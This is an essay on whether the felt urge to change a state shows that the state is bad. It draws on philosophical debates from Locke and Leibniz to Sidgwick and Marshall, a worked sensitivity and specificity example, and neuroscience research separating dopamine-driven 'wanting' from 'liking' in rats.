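# Does the felt urge to change a state show that the state is bad? Pain, mild discomfort, strong desire and meta-preferences

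## What it means for urgency to indicate that a state is bad

People often judge how bad a state is by how much someone wants to get out of it. For example, we presume that someone scrambling to leave a room dislikes being there. Philosophers who ask what makes a life go badly have used this inference, and scientists who study animals have to rely on similar signs because they cannot ask animals how they feel. How reliable the inference is depends a great deal on the case.

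A woman who puts her hand on a hot pan briefly cares about nothing except getting it off. A man whose new shoe pinches slightly on the walk to work thinks now and then of loosening the lace. A reader sixty pages from the end of a gripping novel at one in the morning has twice put the book down and picked it up again, and a phone call would annoy her a good deal. We can't judge how bad these states are from the strength of the urge alone, because the reader feels a much stronger urge than the man with the shoe, yet she is enjoying herself and he is in slight discomfort.

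The woman and the reader both feel strong urgency, a push to change, end or reach something now that holds their attention and is hard to postpone. The man with the shoe feels only a little of it. In *Impulsive action*, the emotion researchers Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld (2014) call much the same thing "control precedence". An impulse that has it persists until the person reaches some end state, restarts after interruptions, biases attention towards whatever fits it, and takes priority over other things the person could be doing. Their examples include someone who carries on with reproaches after the other party has apologised, and someone newly in love whose thoughts return to the beloved even while tying a shoelace, so control precedence isn't limited to misery. On their account, an impulse serves to make one's relation to something either more pleasant or less unpleasant, and it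 can be directed towards a future state as well as away from the present one.

Unpleasantness is the felt negative quality of an experience. The burn is very unpleasant and the shoe slightly so. Aversion is a felt push away from something, which may be an object (the pan) or one's own present experience (the pain). Desire is a felt pull towards something not yet had, such as the last chapter. People ordinarily use "desire" much more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) separates occurrent desires, which are playing some role in a person's mind at the moment, from standing desires, which are not. For example, a man may want new skates for two or three months and think of them only now and again. A standing desire produces no felt urge while it is inactive, so only the felt pull matters for a question about urgency.

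Disvalue, finally, is badness for the one who is in the state, apart from the state's effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that what is good or bad for a person is a different kind of value from moral or aesthetic value. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, describes the theory of ill-being as the part of the theory of well-being that deals with what is bad in itself for subjects. The reader will be tired tomorrow, the shoe may raise a blister, and the burn may scar, but these bad effects are irrelevant to whether the state was bad to be in.

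### Evidence or ingredient

"Urgency indicates badness" can mean that urgency is evidence of badness or that it is part of what badness consists in. A high body temperature, for example, is evidence of infection, though sometimes misleading evidence, since people overheat for other reasons. It is also part of what a fever is, and in that role it cannot mislead, because nobody has a fever at a normal temperature.

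Economists and philosophers have debated the same distinction for preferences. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* separates theories on which satisfying preferences constitutes welfare from approaches on which preferences are only evidence of it. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) reject the constitutive view because people's preferences are not always self-interested, and because false beliefs can lead even a self-interested person to prefer what is worse for them. Both objections are compatible with preferences being decent evidence of welfare much of the time.

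The constituent view of urgency has stronger and weaker forms. On the strongest, some kind of urge is all that is bad about a state. Tranquilism comes close to this, since it holds that a moment is bad exactly to the extent that it contains a conscious need for the present experience to be different. On a weaker form, urgency is one of several things that make a state bad, so a burn is bad partly because it hurts and partly because the woman cannot leave it alone. Severe pain is a poor test case for these views because everyone in the dispute agrees that it is bad, though they disagree about why. A thoroughgoing hedonist will say that it is bad because it is painful, while someone else may say that it is bad because the sufferer cannot stand to remain in it, and both would still pick out the same burns and toothaches as bad.

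The two views differ about the happy novel reader. If urgency is only evidence that a state is bad, the pull she feels is a false alarm, to be weighed against all the times urgency did indicate a bad state. If urgency is itself part of what makes a state bad, her evening is worse in at least one respect because it contains the pull, though someone who holds this view can add that the pleasure more than makes up for it.

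People who think that a person's good consists in getting what they want face a related choice. Heathwood asks them what the corresponding bad would be. It could be having a desire frustrated, or getting something one is averse to. With sixty pages to go, the reader's desire is still unfulfilled. On the frustration view, this may already make her evening worse, depending on how the view treats a desire that is on its way to being fulfilled. On the aversion view it doesn't, because nothing in her situation repels her. So even on views that explain badness in terms of wants and urges, it can matter a good deal whether an urge is toward something or away from it.

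### The need for an independent standard

Anyone who claims that urgency is evidence of badness needs a way to identify bad moments without relying on urgency. Testing the claim means comparing the moments that contain urgency with the moments that are bad. If urgency were used to identify the bad moments, the two would always match, and the comparison could not show that urgency is a poor sign of badness.

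Medical researchers call this mistake incorporation bias. The Catalog of Bias, a reference work on errors in health research, illustrates it with a study of PSA, a blood protein that doctors measure when checking for prostate cancer. The researchers used PSA level as one of the criteria for deciding who had the disease, so they were partly checking the test against itself. Such a study can make a test's accuracy look higher or lower than it is. Someone makes the same mistake if they count every urgent moment as suffering and then report that urgency predicts suffering very well.

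Hersch reports in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* that the philosopher Daniel Hausman accepts the parallel point about preferences, that an economist cannot treat them as evidence of what is good for people without some prior notion of what is good for them. Hausman thinks platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment adds to well-being and illness reduces it. He also holds that for choices to be evidence, the person must have true beliefs about the options, judge competently what is good for them, and aim at their own good. A smoker who knows she would be better off quitting but lights up out of weakness of will fails the last condition.

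Felt urges don't fit these conditions well. Frijda and colleagues describe the appraisal behind an impulse as largely automatic and non-conscious, and as taking a fraction of a second, which leaves little room for competent judgement about one's own good. So if urges are evidence that a state is bad, it must be because the process that generates them responds to bad states, not because the person has weighed the matter up. Whether the process does so is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between urges.

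One candidate for the independent standard is how the state feels. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic value*, argues that a severely painful experience gives its subject evidence that it is bad in some way, and extends this, partly by analogy, to all unpleasant experiences. This evidence lies in the experience and does not depend on what the person feels driven to do about it. But many philosophers think an experience counts as unpleasant because the person having it wants it to stop for its own sake. If they are right, unpleasantness is not fully independent of the urge, and the two agree partly by definition. Their critics reply that people want pain to stop because it is unpleasant, not the reverse.

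Another candidate is the subject's considered judgement of the state, made when she is calm, well informed and under no pressure from it. This judgement can clearly differ from the urge, as when the reader says the next morning that she wouldn't have missed it. But it depends on memory and on the quality of the reflection, and a person who says "it must have been awful, I was desperate to get out" is inferring that the state was bad from the urge itself.

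The last candidate is an objective standard, on which some things are bad for people whatever they feel or think about them. Reichlin (2025) defends a theory of this kind in *The Desirability of the Good*, and notes that interest in such theories comes partly from doubts that a person's good could depend so heavily on their attitudes. Suppose a man's friends all secretly despise him and he never finds out. If that is bad for him in itself, his life contains a great deal of badness that he never feels an urge to change, and urgency seems a much less reliable sign of badness than it does by the standard of feeling.

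We can't say how reliable urgency is until we specify which standard of badness we are using. The choice makes little difference for a burn, because it feels dreadful, the person will say so afterwards, and most lists of objective bads include pain. In other cases the standards may conflict, and then Hersch's main criticism of Hausman applies, which is that platitudes can justify several measures at once but give a policy-maker no way to choose between them when they disagree. Browning (2023), in *Validating indicators of subjective animal welfare*, addresses a version of this problem in which there are no considered judgements to consult. Researchers can usually validate an indicator by manipulating the thing they want to measure and checking that the indicator changes with it, but they have no direct access to how an animal feels. Browning proposes a four-step procedure based on robustness,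 roughly the idea that agreement among indicators that work in different ways is better evidence than any one of them. This seems the sensible policy for human cases too, although it helps least when the indicators conflict.

### Three kinds of reliability

Even given a standard, calling urgency a reliable sign of a bad state could mean three different things. The first is that most bad states come with urgency, which doctors call sensitivity. The second is that urgency is absent from states that are not bad, which they call specificity. A smoke alarm that never stops ringing has perfect sensitivity but no specificity, so it is useless. The third is that stronger urgency indicates a worse state. An ordinary smoke alarm lacks this property, since it is as loud for burnt toast as for a house fire.

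In practice, urgency can have one of these properties without another. A person in a flat, apathetic gloom may feel bad but have no urge to do anything, which is a failure of sensitivity. The novel example is a failure of specificity. Tracking is the most demanding of the three, and anyone who compares how bad two states are by the strength of the urge to escape them relies on it. For this reason, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected to measuring pain by the strength of the urge to end it. Tracking could fail if the strength of an urge also depends on other things. The *Desire* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone may be more disposed to act for a child's welfare when they are wide awake than when they are sleepy, or when the change in welfare is immediate rather than a month away, even though they care about the child equally in each case.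 Urges to escape plausibly vary in the same way. A pain that a person can end immediately may produce a stronger urge than an equal pain that nobody can do anything about.

Frijda and colleagues report that when people rate a past emotional incident for features such as persistence and hold on attention, the summed ratings correlate with how intense they say the emotion was. This doesn't show that urgency tracks badness, because an emotion can be intense without being bad, as when someone is intensely in love. They also suggest that the urge may cause the felt intensity. If so, a rating of intensity is hardly an independent check on the urge.

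### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much specificity matters. Suppose a phone prompts someone at 100 random moments and, by whichever standard one prefers, 30 are bad and 70 are not. The person feels urgency in 24 of the 30 bad moments and in 28 of the other 70.

| Sign | Present in bad moments (of 30) | Present in other moments (of 70) | Probability that a moment with the sign is bad |
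|---|---|---|---|
| Any felt urgency | 24 | 28 | 24/52, about 46% |
| An urge away from the present state | 22 | 4 | 22/26, about 85% |

Urgency is present in 24 of the 30 bad moments, or 80%. But it is present in 52 moments altogether, so a moment with urgency is bad with probability 24/52, or about 46%. Someone who concluded from urgency alone that a moment is bad would therefore be wrong slightly more often than right. Urgency is still evidence that a moment is bad, since the base rate is 30% and only 6 of the 48 moments without urgency are bad, or 12.5%.

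Only urges to get away from the present state count here. A rough test is whether ending the state would quiet the urge, whatever came next. The woman at the stove does not care whether her hand ends up in cold water or in mid-air. The reader's urge to continue fails this test, because shutting the book ends the reading but leaves the urge unchanged. Frijda and colleagues describe what may be the purest urge to get away, in which a person finds a situation unbearable, can think of nothing particular to do about it, and feels only that "this has to end, in any possible way." A horror film needs more care, because the viewer's aversion is to the monster, and he would be cross if someone turned the film off.

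In the example, such urges occur in 22 of the bad moments and 4 of the others, so the probability that a moment with one is bad rises to 22/26, or about 85%. The narrower sign misses two more bad moments than the broader one, perhaps because the person felt only a pull toward something, as a thirsty walker might toward a stream. For most purposes the narrower sign is still much better, because specificity rises from 60% to about 94% while sensitivity falls only from 80% to about 73%.

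However, the 85% also depends on how common bad moments are. If only 10 moments in 100 were bad, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the figure would drop to about 59% for urges away from the present state and 18% for urgency of any kind. The counts also don't measure tracking, because they record whether an urge was present but not how strong it was.

They also depend on the 28 urgent moments being harmless, which someone might dispute. A person who wants tea and has none typically finds the lack of it unpleasant. If something like this is true of every desire, then the reader's evening is partly unpleasant after all, and many of the 28 moments are bad in at least one respect.

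## Whether desire is a kind of pain: Locke, Bain, Sidgwick and Marshall

The best-known claim that every desire is unpleasant comes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. If he was right, a felt urge to change a moment always shows that something in it is unpleasant, even if the moment is not bad on the whole.

### Locke's uneasiness

Locke reached this view while asking what makes people act. At first he accepted the usual answer, that the greater good in view moves us. He changed his mind after criticism from his friend William Molyneux, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Book II, Chapter XXI, he says instead that some present "uneasiness" determines the will whenever people change what they are doing. Uneasiness includes bodily pain and any disquiet of mind. The most pressing uneasiness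 usually determines the will, although people can hold back and examine a desire before they act on it. Desire, for Locke, is the uneasiness of lacking some good. Tranquilism is a modern relative of this view.

He adds a strong tracking claim, that desire and uneasiness are equal in strength, so someone who wants a thing very badly is very uneasy without it. But he doesn't think that we suffer for every good we lack in proportion to how good it is, since we can think calmly of a great good that we have never counted as part of our own happiness. Pain, by contrast, always brings an equally strong desire for relief.

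Locke's main evidence is a drunkard who sees that he is losing his health and money. The man admits that these matter far more than drink, and between drinking bouts he resolves to reform. But at his usual drinking hour he misses his companions, and his uneasiness drives him back to the tavern. Since the drunkard acknowledged the greater good all along, Locke concludes that a good does not move people until they feel uneasy at lacking it. He also argues that only uneasiness can move them, because it is present and the good is absent.

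Locke's drunkard shows that people can admit that something is better without pursuing it. It doesn't follow that whatever else is needed to move them is unpleasant. Perhaps he goes to the tavern because he pictures the evening vividly and looks forward to it, and he feels that pleasant anticipation in the present just as he would feel a pang.

### Leibniz's reply

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz explained such cases partly by how vivid our thoughts are. In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a section-by-section response to Locke's book, he says that people mostly think about things like virtue in words, with the things themselves almost absent from their minds. These "blind thoughts", as he calls them, have little force against a lively feeling. Locke never replied. According to Jonathan Bennett's *Leibniz's New Essays*, Leibniz finished the work at about the time Locke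 died, and left it unpublished partly because he had written it in the hope of a reply.

Leibniz argues that desire itself involves only "a disposition to suffering". When we have an appetite, tiny disturbances occur in us that would hurt if they were much stronger, but that we don't notice at their actual strength. He calls them "semi-sufferings". In his usage, for example, appetite becomes hunger once the disturbance in the stomach is strong enough to cause discomfort. Overcoming one semi-suffering after another gives us semi-pleasures, which add up to a real pleasure. He therefore thinks that constant disquiet is essential to the happiness of created beings, which consists in continual progress towards greater goods. Complete attainment would leave them "insensate and stupefied".

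Sufferings too small to notice seem impossible to check for, but Leibniz's better point, which doesn't depend on them, is that something that would be painful if it were stronger need not be painful now. Very hot water scalds, but a warm bath doesn't scald even slightly. Leibniz also argues that if the elements of desire were real sufferings, we would be wretched whenever we eagerly pursued our own good, and he thinks the opposite is true.

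### Pleasure and pain as motive power

Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* quotes the nineteenth-century Scottish philosopher and psychologist Alexander Bain as holding that pleasure and pain, as we actually experience them, are "identical with motive power". Herbert Spencer similarly defined pleasure as a feeling that we try to bring into consciousness and keep there. On Spencer's definition, people can act to gain or keep a pleasure without being in any discomfort. But if pain is identical with motive power, a worse pain must motivate more strongly, and the strength of the urge to escape a pain would always reflect how bad the pain was.

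Sidgwick grants that pleasures normally stimulate people to keep them and pains stimulate people to remove them, but he denies that the strength of the stimulus matches the strength of the feeling. He says exciting pleasures can stimulate people more strongly than their pleasantness would predict. Some of his evidence comes from Bain, who describes a state of "passion" in which a person is moved by the excitement around a pleasure as well as by its real value. Bain thought this hardly happens while someone is actually feeling the pleasure, but Sidgwick thinks it clearly does. The novel reader is a fair example, since the last chapters may be no more enjoyable than a quiet one near the start, yet they are much harder to put down.

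Bain also suggested that acute feelings stimulate the will more than equivalent "massive" ones. Shaver (2016), in *Sidgwick on Pleasure*, explains the distinction with Bain's own examples, the prick of a pin for acute feelings and the depression of general fatigue for massive ones. Bain lists gloom and despair among the massive pains, and says they weaken people and discourage exertion "although their motive force ought to be great". This admission is awkward, because if pain just is motive power, a great pain cannot have little motive force.

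Sidgwick finds that being tickled ordinarily produces a strong urge to make it stop, although it is only slightly painful or not painful at all. Tickling is a harder case than the novel for the view that urgency is a sign of pain, because the person being tickled wants to escape a present sensation. An urge to escape the present state was the more reliable sign in the earlier example, but here it is misleading, or at least far stronger than the pain would warrant. Shaver mentions that the urge might be a reflex, but it would still be a strong urge to escape accompanied by very little pain. Itch, which scientists have since studied in some detail, raises a similar problem.

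### The toothache that stops pushing

Conversely, Sidgwick says that a dull toothache that has gone on for a long time and no longer alarms the sufferer sometimes seems "to lose its felt stimulus to action" while remaining a pain. But he then takes much of this back, saying that we may properly call the stimulus latent because, if asked whether we'd like to be rid of even a mild toothache, we would certainly say yes. He makes the same allowance for pleasures of rest. A man in a warm bath feels no need to do anything, but he is ready to resist an interruption. Shaver suggests the example of someone threatening to drain the water.

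If latent pushes count, the toothache is no exception to Bain's view, and Sidgwick's case against Bain has to rest on exciting pleasures and tickling. Shaver reads Sidgwick as accepting this. But a latent push is not felt, so the toothache is still an exception to the claim that bad states come with felt urgency. Someone may read the newspaper for an hour with a tooth aching and no urge to do anything about it. An observer who only watched for signs of urgency would miss the pain, but would learn of it by asking.

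A latent push is probably not what Bain needs, either. Some philosophers think an ache hurts only because the sufferer wants it to stop. Even if they are right, that want has to persist while she reads the paper and feels no push, so it is very different from motive power. She would also say "yes" to losing a slight ache and to losing a worse one, so we can tell from her answer that she is in pain but not how much.

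### Towards a thing and away from a feeling

None of this yet answers Locke, because a desire might be a pain even if the strength of pains doesn't match the strength of pushes. Sidgwick concedes that desire resembles pain in that both involve a felt stimulus to pass from the present state into a different one. But he thinks aversion to pain is an impulse to leave the present state for some other, which the person thinks of only as different from this one, while desire is primarily an impulse towards a particular future result that the person has in mind.

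A desire tends to become painful when something blocks it. On Sidgwick's account, the pain of a strong blocked desire then produces a second impulse, an aversion to the state of desiring. The desire and the aversion are easy to confuse because getting the desired thing satisfies both, but suppressing the desire satisfies only the aversion. Suppose a woman wants tea and finds the tin empty and the shops shut. Only tea will satisfy her desire, but her dislike of wanting it would also go away if she became absorbed in a phone call and forgot about the tea.

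This offers a test of Locke's view. If desire were only an uneasiness to be removed, losing a desire should be about as welcome as fulfilling it. Sometimes it is, as when a person on a diet is glad to stop thinking about cake. But the novel reader would surely refuse an offer to make her stop caring how the book ends. Sidgwick finds a similar division in sympathy. Someone who hears of another's suffering may feel both an impulse to relieve it and a selfish impulse to think about something else, and only the selfish one is aimed at ending their own discomfort.

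Elsewhere in *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick says he can find no evidence that our original impulses were all directed towards pleasure or away from pain. As far as he can tell, children have impulses towards other things alongside the desire for pleasure. Even if all our desires did begin as attempts to escape pain, that would not settle how they feel now.

Locke counted hunger among the natural uneasinesses, but Sidgwick says that he does not find it at all painful as a normal part of life, only when he is ill or a meal is abnormally late. He describes hunger as a direct impulse to eat, distinct from the wish for the pleasure of eating, and points out that gourmands do things to stimulate it. This doesn't prove that hunger is painless, since a gourmand might accept some pain now for more pleasure later, but working up an appetite doesn't usually feel like a sacrifice.

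The wish to win a game is a better example. Before a game starts, an ordinary player has no desire for victory and may find it hard to imagine caring about it. He wants the excitement of the contest, but he gets the full excitement only if he comes to want to win, and competing produces this desire. As the desire grows stronger, the game becomes more enjoyable. If desire were painful in proportion to its strength, we would expect increasing pain here, and Sidgwick detects none.

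A follower of Locke could reply that the desire is painful but the growing excitement outweighs the pain, which is consistent with the game being pleasant as a whole. But the desire seems to be part of what makes the game pleasant, since a player who doesn't care about the result tends to find it rather dull. Someone who says the desire is also painful therefore needs evidence of the pain other than the theory that all desire contains it.

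It can also be hard to tell whether a desire is thwarted. A tennis opponent obstructs every shot, but nobody would enjoy the match without one. *Methods of Ethics* discusses the psychologist G. F. Stout's theory that unimpeded progress towards an end is pleasant, while thwarted activity is painful in proportion to its intensity and how much it is hindered. Stout allows that a struggle that is not too long or intense can add far more to the pleasure of success than the pain it causes. Sidgwick thinks this qualification makes the theory unimportant for practical purposes. He asks instead whether the person feels thwarted in *acting* towards the goal, and thinks a desire can be free of pain even when the goal is still far off. By this test, the opponent obstructs the victory but doesn't thwart the desire, because the player can always hit the next ball.

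If Sidgwick is right, some of the 28 supposedly harmless moments in the earlier example may need reclassifying. Suppose that in 10 of them something was blocking the person's desire and this was unpleasant. The share of the 52 urgent moments that were bad in at least one respect would then rise from 46% to about 65% (34 moments), and on Locke's view it would be 100%.

### Feeling that seems desirable

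Having rejected the push as a measure of pleasure, Sidgwick defines pleasure as a feeling that intelligent beings, when they experience it, "at least implicitly" apprehend as desirable or, when comparing feelings, as preferable. Pain is the reverse. He had considered the idea that pleasure is a simple quality of feeling, like sweetness, which we can recognise but not define, but the only quality he could find in common between refined intellectual pleasures and coarse sensual ones was that they were in some sense desirable. The judgement that a feeling is desirable concerns the feeling alone, apart from its causes and effects, and nobody else can overrule the person who has the feeling.

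This definition fits Sidgwick's examples. An exciting pleasure can arouse strong desire without seeming especially desirable as a feeling, and a tickle can make someone pull away without seeming very bad. The definition also leaves open whether pleasure really is good. Shaver reads "apprehended" as meaning that the feeling appears desirable, so a Stoic could agree that a pleasant feeling appears desirable but insist that the appearance is an illusion. Other interpreters, including Roger Crisp and Thomas Hurka, suspect that Sidgwick believed in a simple feeling of pleasantness despite what he says.

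Shaver accepts much of the definition but doubts that Sidgwick gives us a good reason to prefer "seems desirable" to "is desired". A depressed person may have no motivation to do anything about the depression and still want the feeling to go away. If we count that want and ignore what the person feels driven to do, an account based on desire seems to handle the case equally well. The state might also distort how bad it seems, just as it distorts motivation. Someone who has been depressed for years might no longer find it so bad. Shaver doesn't think this objection is conclusive, because it isn't clear that depression has this effect, and if it did, the state might not really be painful. But the objection does mean we cannot assume that whatever weakens a person's urge to leave a state has no effect on how bad the state seems to them.

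### The exchange with Marshall

In 1892 Sidgwick defended his view of desire in the journal *Mind* against the American writer Henry Rutgers Marshall, who had published *The physical basis of pleasure and pain* there the year before. Marshall held that desire, aversion and suspense are always painful. Sidgwick replied in *The feeling-tone of desire and aversion* that desire and aversion are often neutral or pleasant, and that desire is pleasant more often than not. Marshall continued the exchange later that year with a four-page note, *The definition of desire*. As its title suggests, the two men disagreed partly about what the word "desire" means.

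Sidgwick thought that Marshall was using "desire" in an unusual sense. He had a similar complaint about Bain, who defined desire as having a motive without being able to act on it. In Bain's example, a man in a gloomy room thinks of daylight, gets up and walks out. A prisoner who has the same thought can only long for daylight, so on Bain's definition only the prisoner has a desire. Sidgwick replied that if the prisoner got hold of a file, it would be absurd to say that he stopped desiring freedom when he started filing the bars. Sidgwick agreed that if we restrict the word to blocked motives, desire is very liable to be painful, though less so when there is hope, as with a hungry man waiting for his soup. But this doesn't support the claim that the novel reader's pull is painful, because nothing is stopping her from turning the page.

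He also gave reasons why people might think that desire is always painful. One is that desire resembles pain. Both are restless, and it is easy to slide from calling a state restless to calling it uncomfortable. Leibniz objected to much the same slide in Locke. Another is that people who hold the view tend to consider only special cases, in which the desire is very prominent and is indeed painful. This seems plausible. Someone whose work is going well rarely notices how much they want to finish it, but they notice at once when the computer crashes. If we judge desire by the occasions on which we notice it, our sample will include too many bad ones.

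Sidgwick's last suggestion was that people differ, so that "desire is painful" is truer of some than of others. This is a reason for caution about everyone's introspective evidence, including his own. Locke thought that anyone who reflected on himself would quickly find desire to be uneasy, and Sidgwick confidently reported the opposite. Both may have described themselves accurately. But a single clear case of painless desire would refute Locke and Marshall, while Sidgwick can accept any number of painful desires. Locke and Marshall could insist that the pain in the apparent exceptions is too faint to notice. Such pains would be Leibniz's semi-sufferings, which Leibniz would not call suffering because he thought a person had to be aware of suffering.

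## How the brain produces an urge, and how urges come apart from enjoyment

Locke and Sidgwick relied on introspection and reached opposite conclusions about desire. Another approach is to find out what causes an urge, then test whether changing those causes can strengthen or weaken it without changing how pleasant anything is.

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists explained motivation by "drives", which work rather like Locke's uneasiness. A wolf's need for food builds up a drive that makes it hunt, and eating reduces the drive. Anselme and Robinson (2015), in *"Wanting," "Liking," and Their Relation to Consciousness*, explain why psychologists came to doubt this theory. Animals drink more of a saccharin solution than of water, although saccharin doesn't nourish them. Food put directly into the stomach does little to reduce appetite unless the amount is very large. If the urge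 to eat were simply a discomfort caused by lack of food, food in the stomach should remove it.

Incentive theories explain motivation largely by what makes particular things attractive. As Berridge (2018) explains in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to motivate. In the 1980s Frederick Toates added that how much power the cue has depends on the body's current state.

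### From a smell to an urge

Suppose a woman who has skipped breakfast walks past a bakery at noon. The smell of bread is a cue that she has learned predicts food. On Toates's view, her hunger and the cue combine, so the smell would affect her much less after a large lunch. Hunger alone may leave her vaguely restless, but when she also smells the bread, she wants bread in particular.

Brain systems, many of which use the chemical dopamine, then give the smell "incentive salience", a motivational weight that draws attention to a thing and encourages approach. Threats can acquire a similar weight, which draws attention but promotes defence or escape. The term "motivational salience" covers both kinds of weight.

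Motivational salience is one of several things that direct attention. A car alarm draws the woman's attention because it is loud and sudden, whatever it means to her. If she is looking for a friend in a red coat, she notices red things. The smell of bread distracts her because she associates it with food, even if it is faint and irrelevant to finding her friend. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis showed this effect in 2011. They first rewarded people for finding shapes of certain colours, then gave them a search task in which colour was irrelevant. Shapes in the previously rewarded colours still slowed people down, although they were not especially conspicuous.

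Pain can hold attention in more than one of these ways. Eccleston and Crombez (1999), in *Pain demands attention*, argued that pain interrupts what people are doing and creates an urge to escape, and they suggested thinking of chronic pain as chronic interruption. In their account, how much pain interrupts depends on its intensity, but also on how new, unpredictable and threatening it is, and on what else is going on. If they are right, a twinge in the chest may hold someone's attention far more when he suspects a heart attack than when he knows he has strained a muscle, even if it hurts just as much both times.

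The capture of attention comes with a readiness to act. The woman slows down and turns towards the door before she has considered whether she has time to stop. Something similar happens in rats that have learned to press a lever for sugar and, separately, that a sound predicts sugar. The sound sets off a burst of pressing. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes experiments in which researchers put amphetamine, a drug that boosts dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain. The drug enlarged the bursts but didn't increase pressing between sounds. The bursts came and went with the sound, which lasted about half a minute.

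The woman may hardly notice an urge if she can walk in and buy a roll, but she is likely to notice it much more if she has to wait in a long queue while the smell keeps renewing the urge. There is some evidence that obstruction strengthens motivation. Anselme and Robinson report that people who had failed to win a five-dollar gift card would pay more for one, yet were more likely to trade it away for an equivalent card. They also report that near-misses in gambling are less pleasant than clear losses but produce a stronger urge to keep playing. However, willingness to pay is only an indirect measure of a felt urge, and obstruction doesn't always strengthen one. The rats' bursts of pressing suggest that the woman's urge might fade quickly if she walked on and left the smell behind.

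### 'Wanting', liking and reasoned wanting

In their 1998 review *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argued that dopamine is responsible for incentive salience, and that it produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor the learning used to predict it. Their argument opposed a popular view of dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical. They call incentive salience 'wanting' and the basic pleasure reaction to a reward 'liking', with both words in quotation marks.

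Researchers measure 'liking' in rats by putting a liquid in the animal's mouth and filming its face. Rats respond to sweet tastes with tongue movements and paw licking, and to bitter ones with gapes and headshakes. Human babies and other primates have similar facial reactions. The method is useful because the animal doesn't have to work for the food or approach it.

By this measure, 'liking' can remain when 'wanting' is almost gone. Anselme and Robinson describe rats with extensive damage to their dopamine neurons, which stop seeking food and drink and would die without help, but still show normal 'liking' when someone puts sweet food in their mouths. 'Wanting' can also increase without a matching increase in 'liking'. Mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels pursue sugar more eagerly than ordinary mice, but their faces show no greater 'liking'. Electrically stimulating a rat's lateral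 hypothalamus makes the rat eat more, while its facial reactions to tastes become more negative. 'Liking' seems to depend on small "hedonic hotspots" that respond to opioids and to the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals.

Both differ from reasoned wanting, in which a person thinks an outcome would be good and plans to bring it about. Zhang and colleagues suggest that 'wanting' normally adds force to such plans, but that the two can conflict. Repeated use of some drugs may make dopamine systems lastingly over-reactive, which Berridge and Robinson call incentive sensitisation. A person who has decided to stay off cocaine, and no longer expects to enjoy it much, can then still feel a powerful urge to take it when they see something associated with it.

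So the novel reader's pull towards the last chapter isn't proof that she is enjoying the book, or evidence of displeasure, since a state with little pleasure in it may be neutral.

### An urge that changes before experience does

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational 'Wanting'*, tested whether a cue can become attractive when the animal has learned only bad things about it. They trained rats (apparently 12 in the main group) in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall with a particular sound. Each time, a tube then delivered a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever predicted sugar and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

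One night the researchers gave the rats injections that mimic the effects of severe salt deficiency, a state they had never been in. The next day they presented the levers again without delivering any salt. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it within seconds and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever. Several days later, after their sodium had returned to normal, the rats largely lost their attraction to the salt lever.

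The rats had only ever found such strong salt disgusting, so a memory of pleasure can't explain the attraction. Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a model of such changes, based partly on a similar experiment that used tones instead of levers. In ordinary learning models, a cue has a learned value V, which is roughly the total reward the animal expects after the cue, with later rewards counting for less. V changes only when the animal experiences outcomes better or worse than it expected. Zhang and colleagues' model also includes a positive number, κ (kappa), that represents the current state of the body and brain. It is 1 when the state is the same as during learning, above 1 when an appetite or drug increases motivation, and below 1 when something like a full stomach reduces it.

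In its simplest form, the model calculates how strongly the cue attracts the animal now as either V × κ or V + log κ (natural logarithm). V itself stays in memory unchanged. In the paper's example, the value V of a cue for nasty salt after t rounds of training is −1.3 × (1 − e^(−t/3)), or about −1.25 after ten rounds. The table shows what happens to this cue when κ changes.

| κ | V × κ | V + log κ |
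|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.25 | −2.86 |
| 1 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 2 | −2.51 | −0.56 |
| 4 | −5.01 | +0.13 |
| 5 | −6.27 | +0.36 |

Multiplying the salt lever's negative value by a positive κ always gives a negative number, so multiplication can't make the lever attractive. A strong appetite for salt would make the rat avoid the lever more. Adding log κ instead can raise the value above zero, which here happens once κ exceeds about 3.5. If salt were now worth +1.3 to the rat and the rat had to relearn the cue's value at its original rate, it would have to taste the salt three times before the lever's value rose above zero, but the real rats approached the lever without tasting any.

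Multiplication would also work if κ could be negative, but this would reverse the ranking of the cues. Suppose cues for weak, medium and strong salt have values of −0.5, −1 and −1.5. Multiplying by −1 would make the cue for strong salt the most attractive, though it had been the worst. With κ at 5, the additive form gives about 1.1, 0.6 and 0.1, so the least bad cue becomes the best. Zhang and colleagues think the additive form is closer to what happens when a whole group of tastes changes from bad to good.

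If κ applied to every cue, the additive form would make a cue attractive even if it predicted no reward. With κ = 5, for example, its value would be 0 + log 5, or about 1.6. The model therefore applies κ only to the cues that belong to a particular appetite, but it doesn't explain how the brain does this. It uses the multiplicative form when a cue's pull only grows or shrinks and the additive form when the pull changes direction, so it doesn't predict which of these will happen. The model describes the salt result well, but other explanations could fit too.

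Robinson and Berridge's study is better evidence that urges can be independent of past experience than that they can be independent of pleasure, because over 80% of the rats showed 'liking' reactions to the lever itself in the new state, and they also 'liked' the salt when they finally tasted it. An experiment with amphetamine separates urges from pleasure more clearly. Zhang and colleagues describe rats that learned that one cue leads to a second cue and then to sugar. Amphetamine, or earlier bingeing on it, increased the response of certain neurons to the second cue, the one closest to the reward, but not their response to the sugar or the rats' 'liking' of it.

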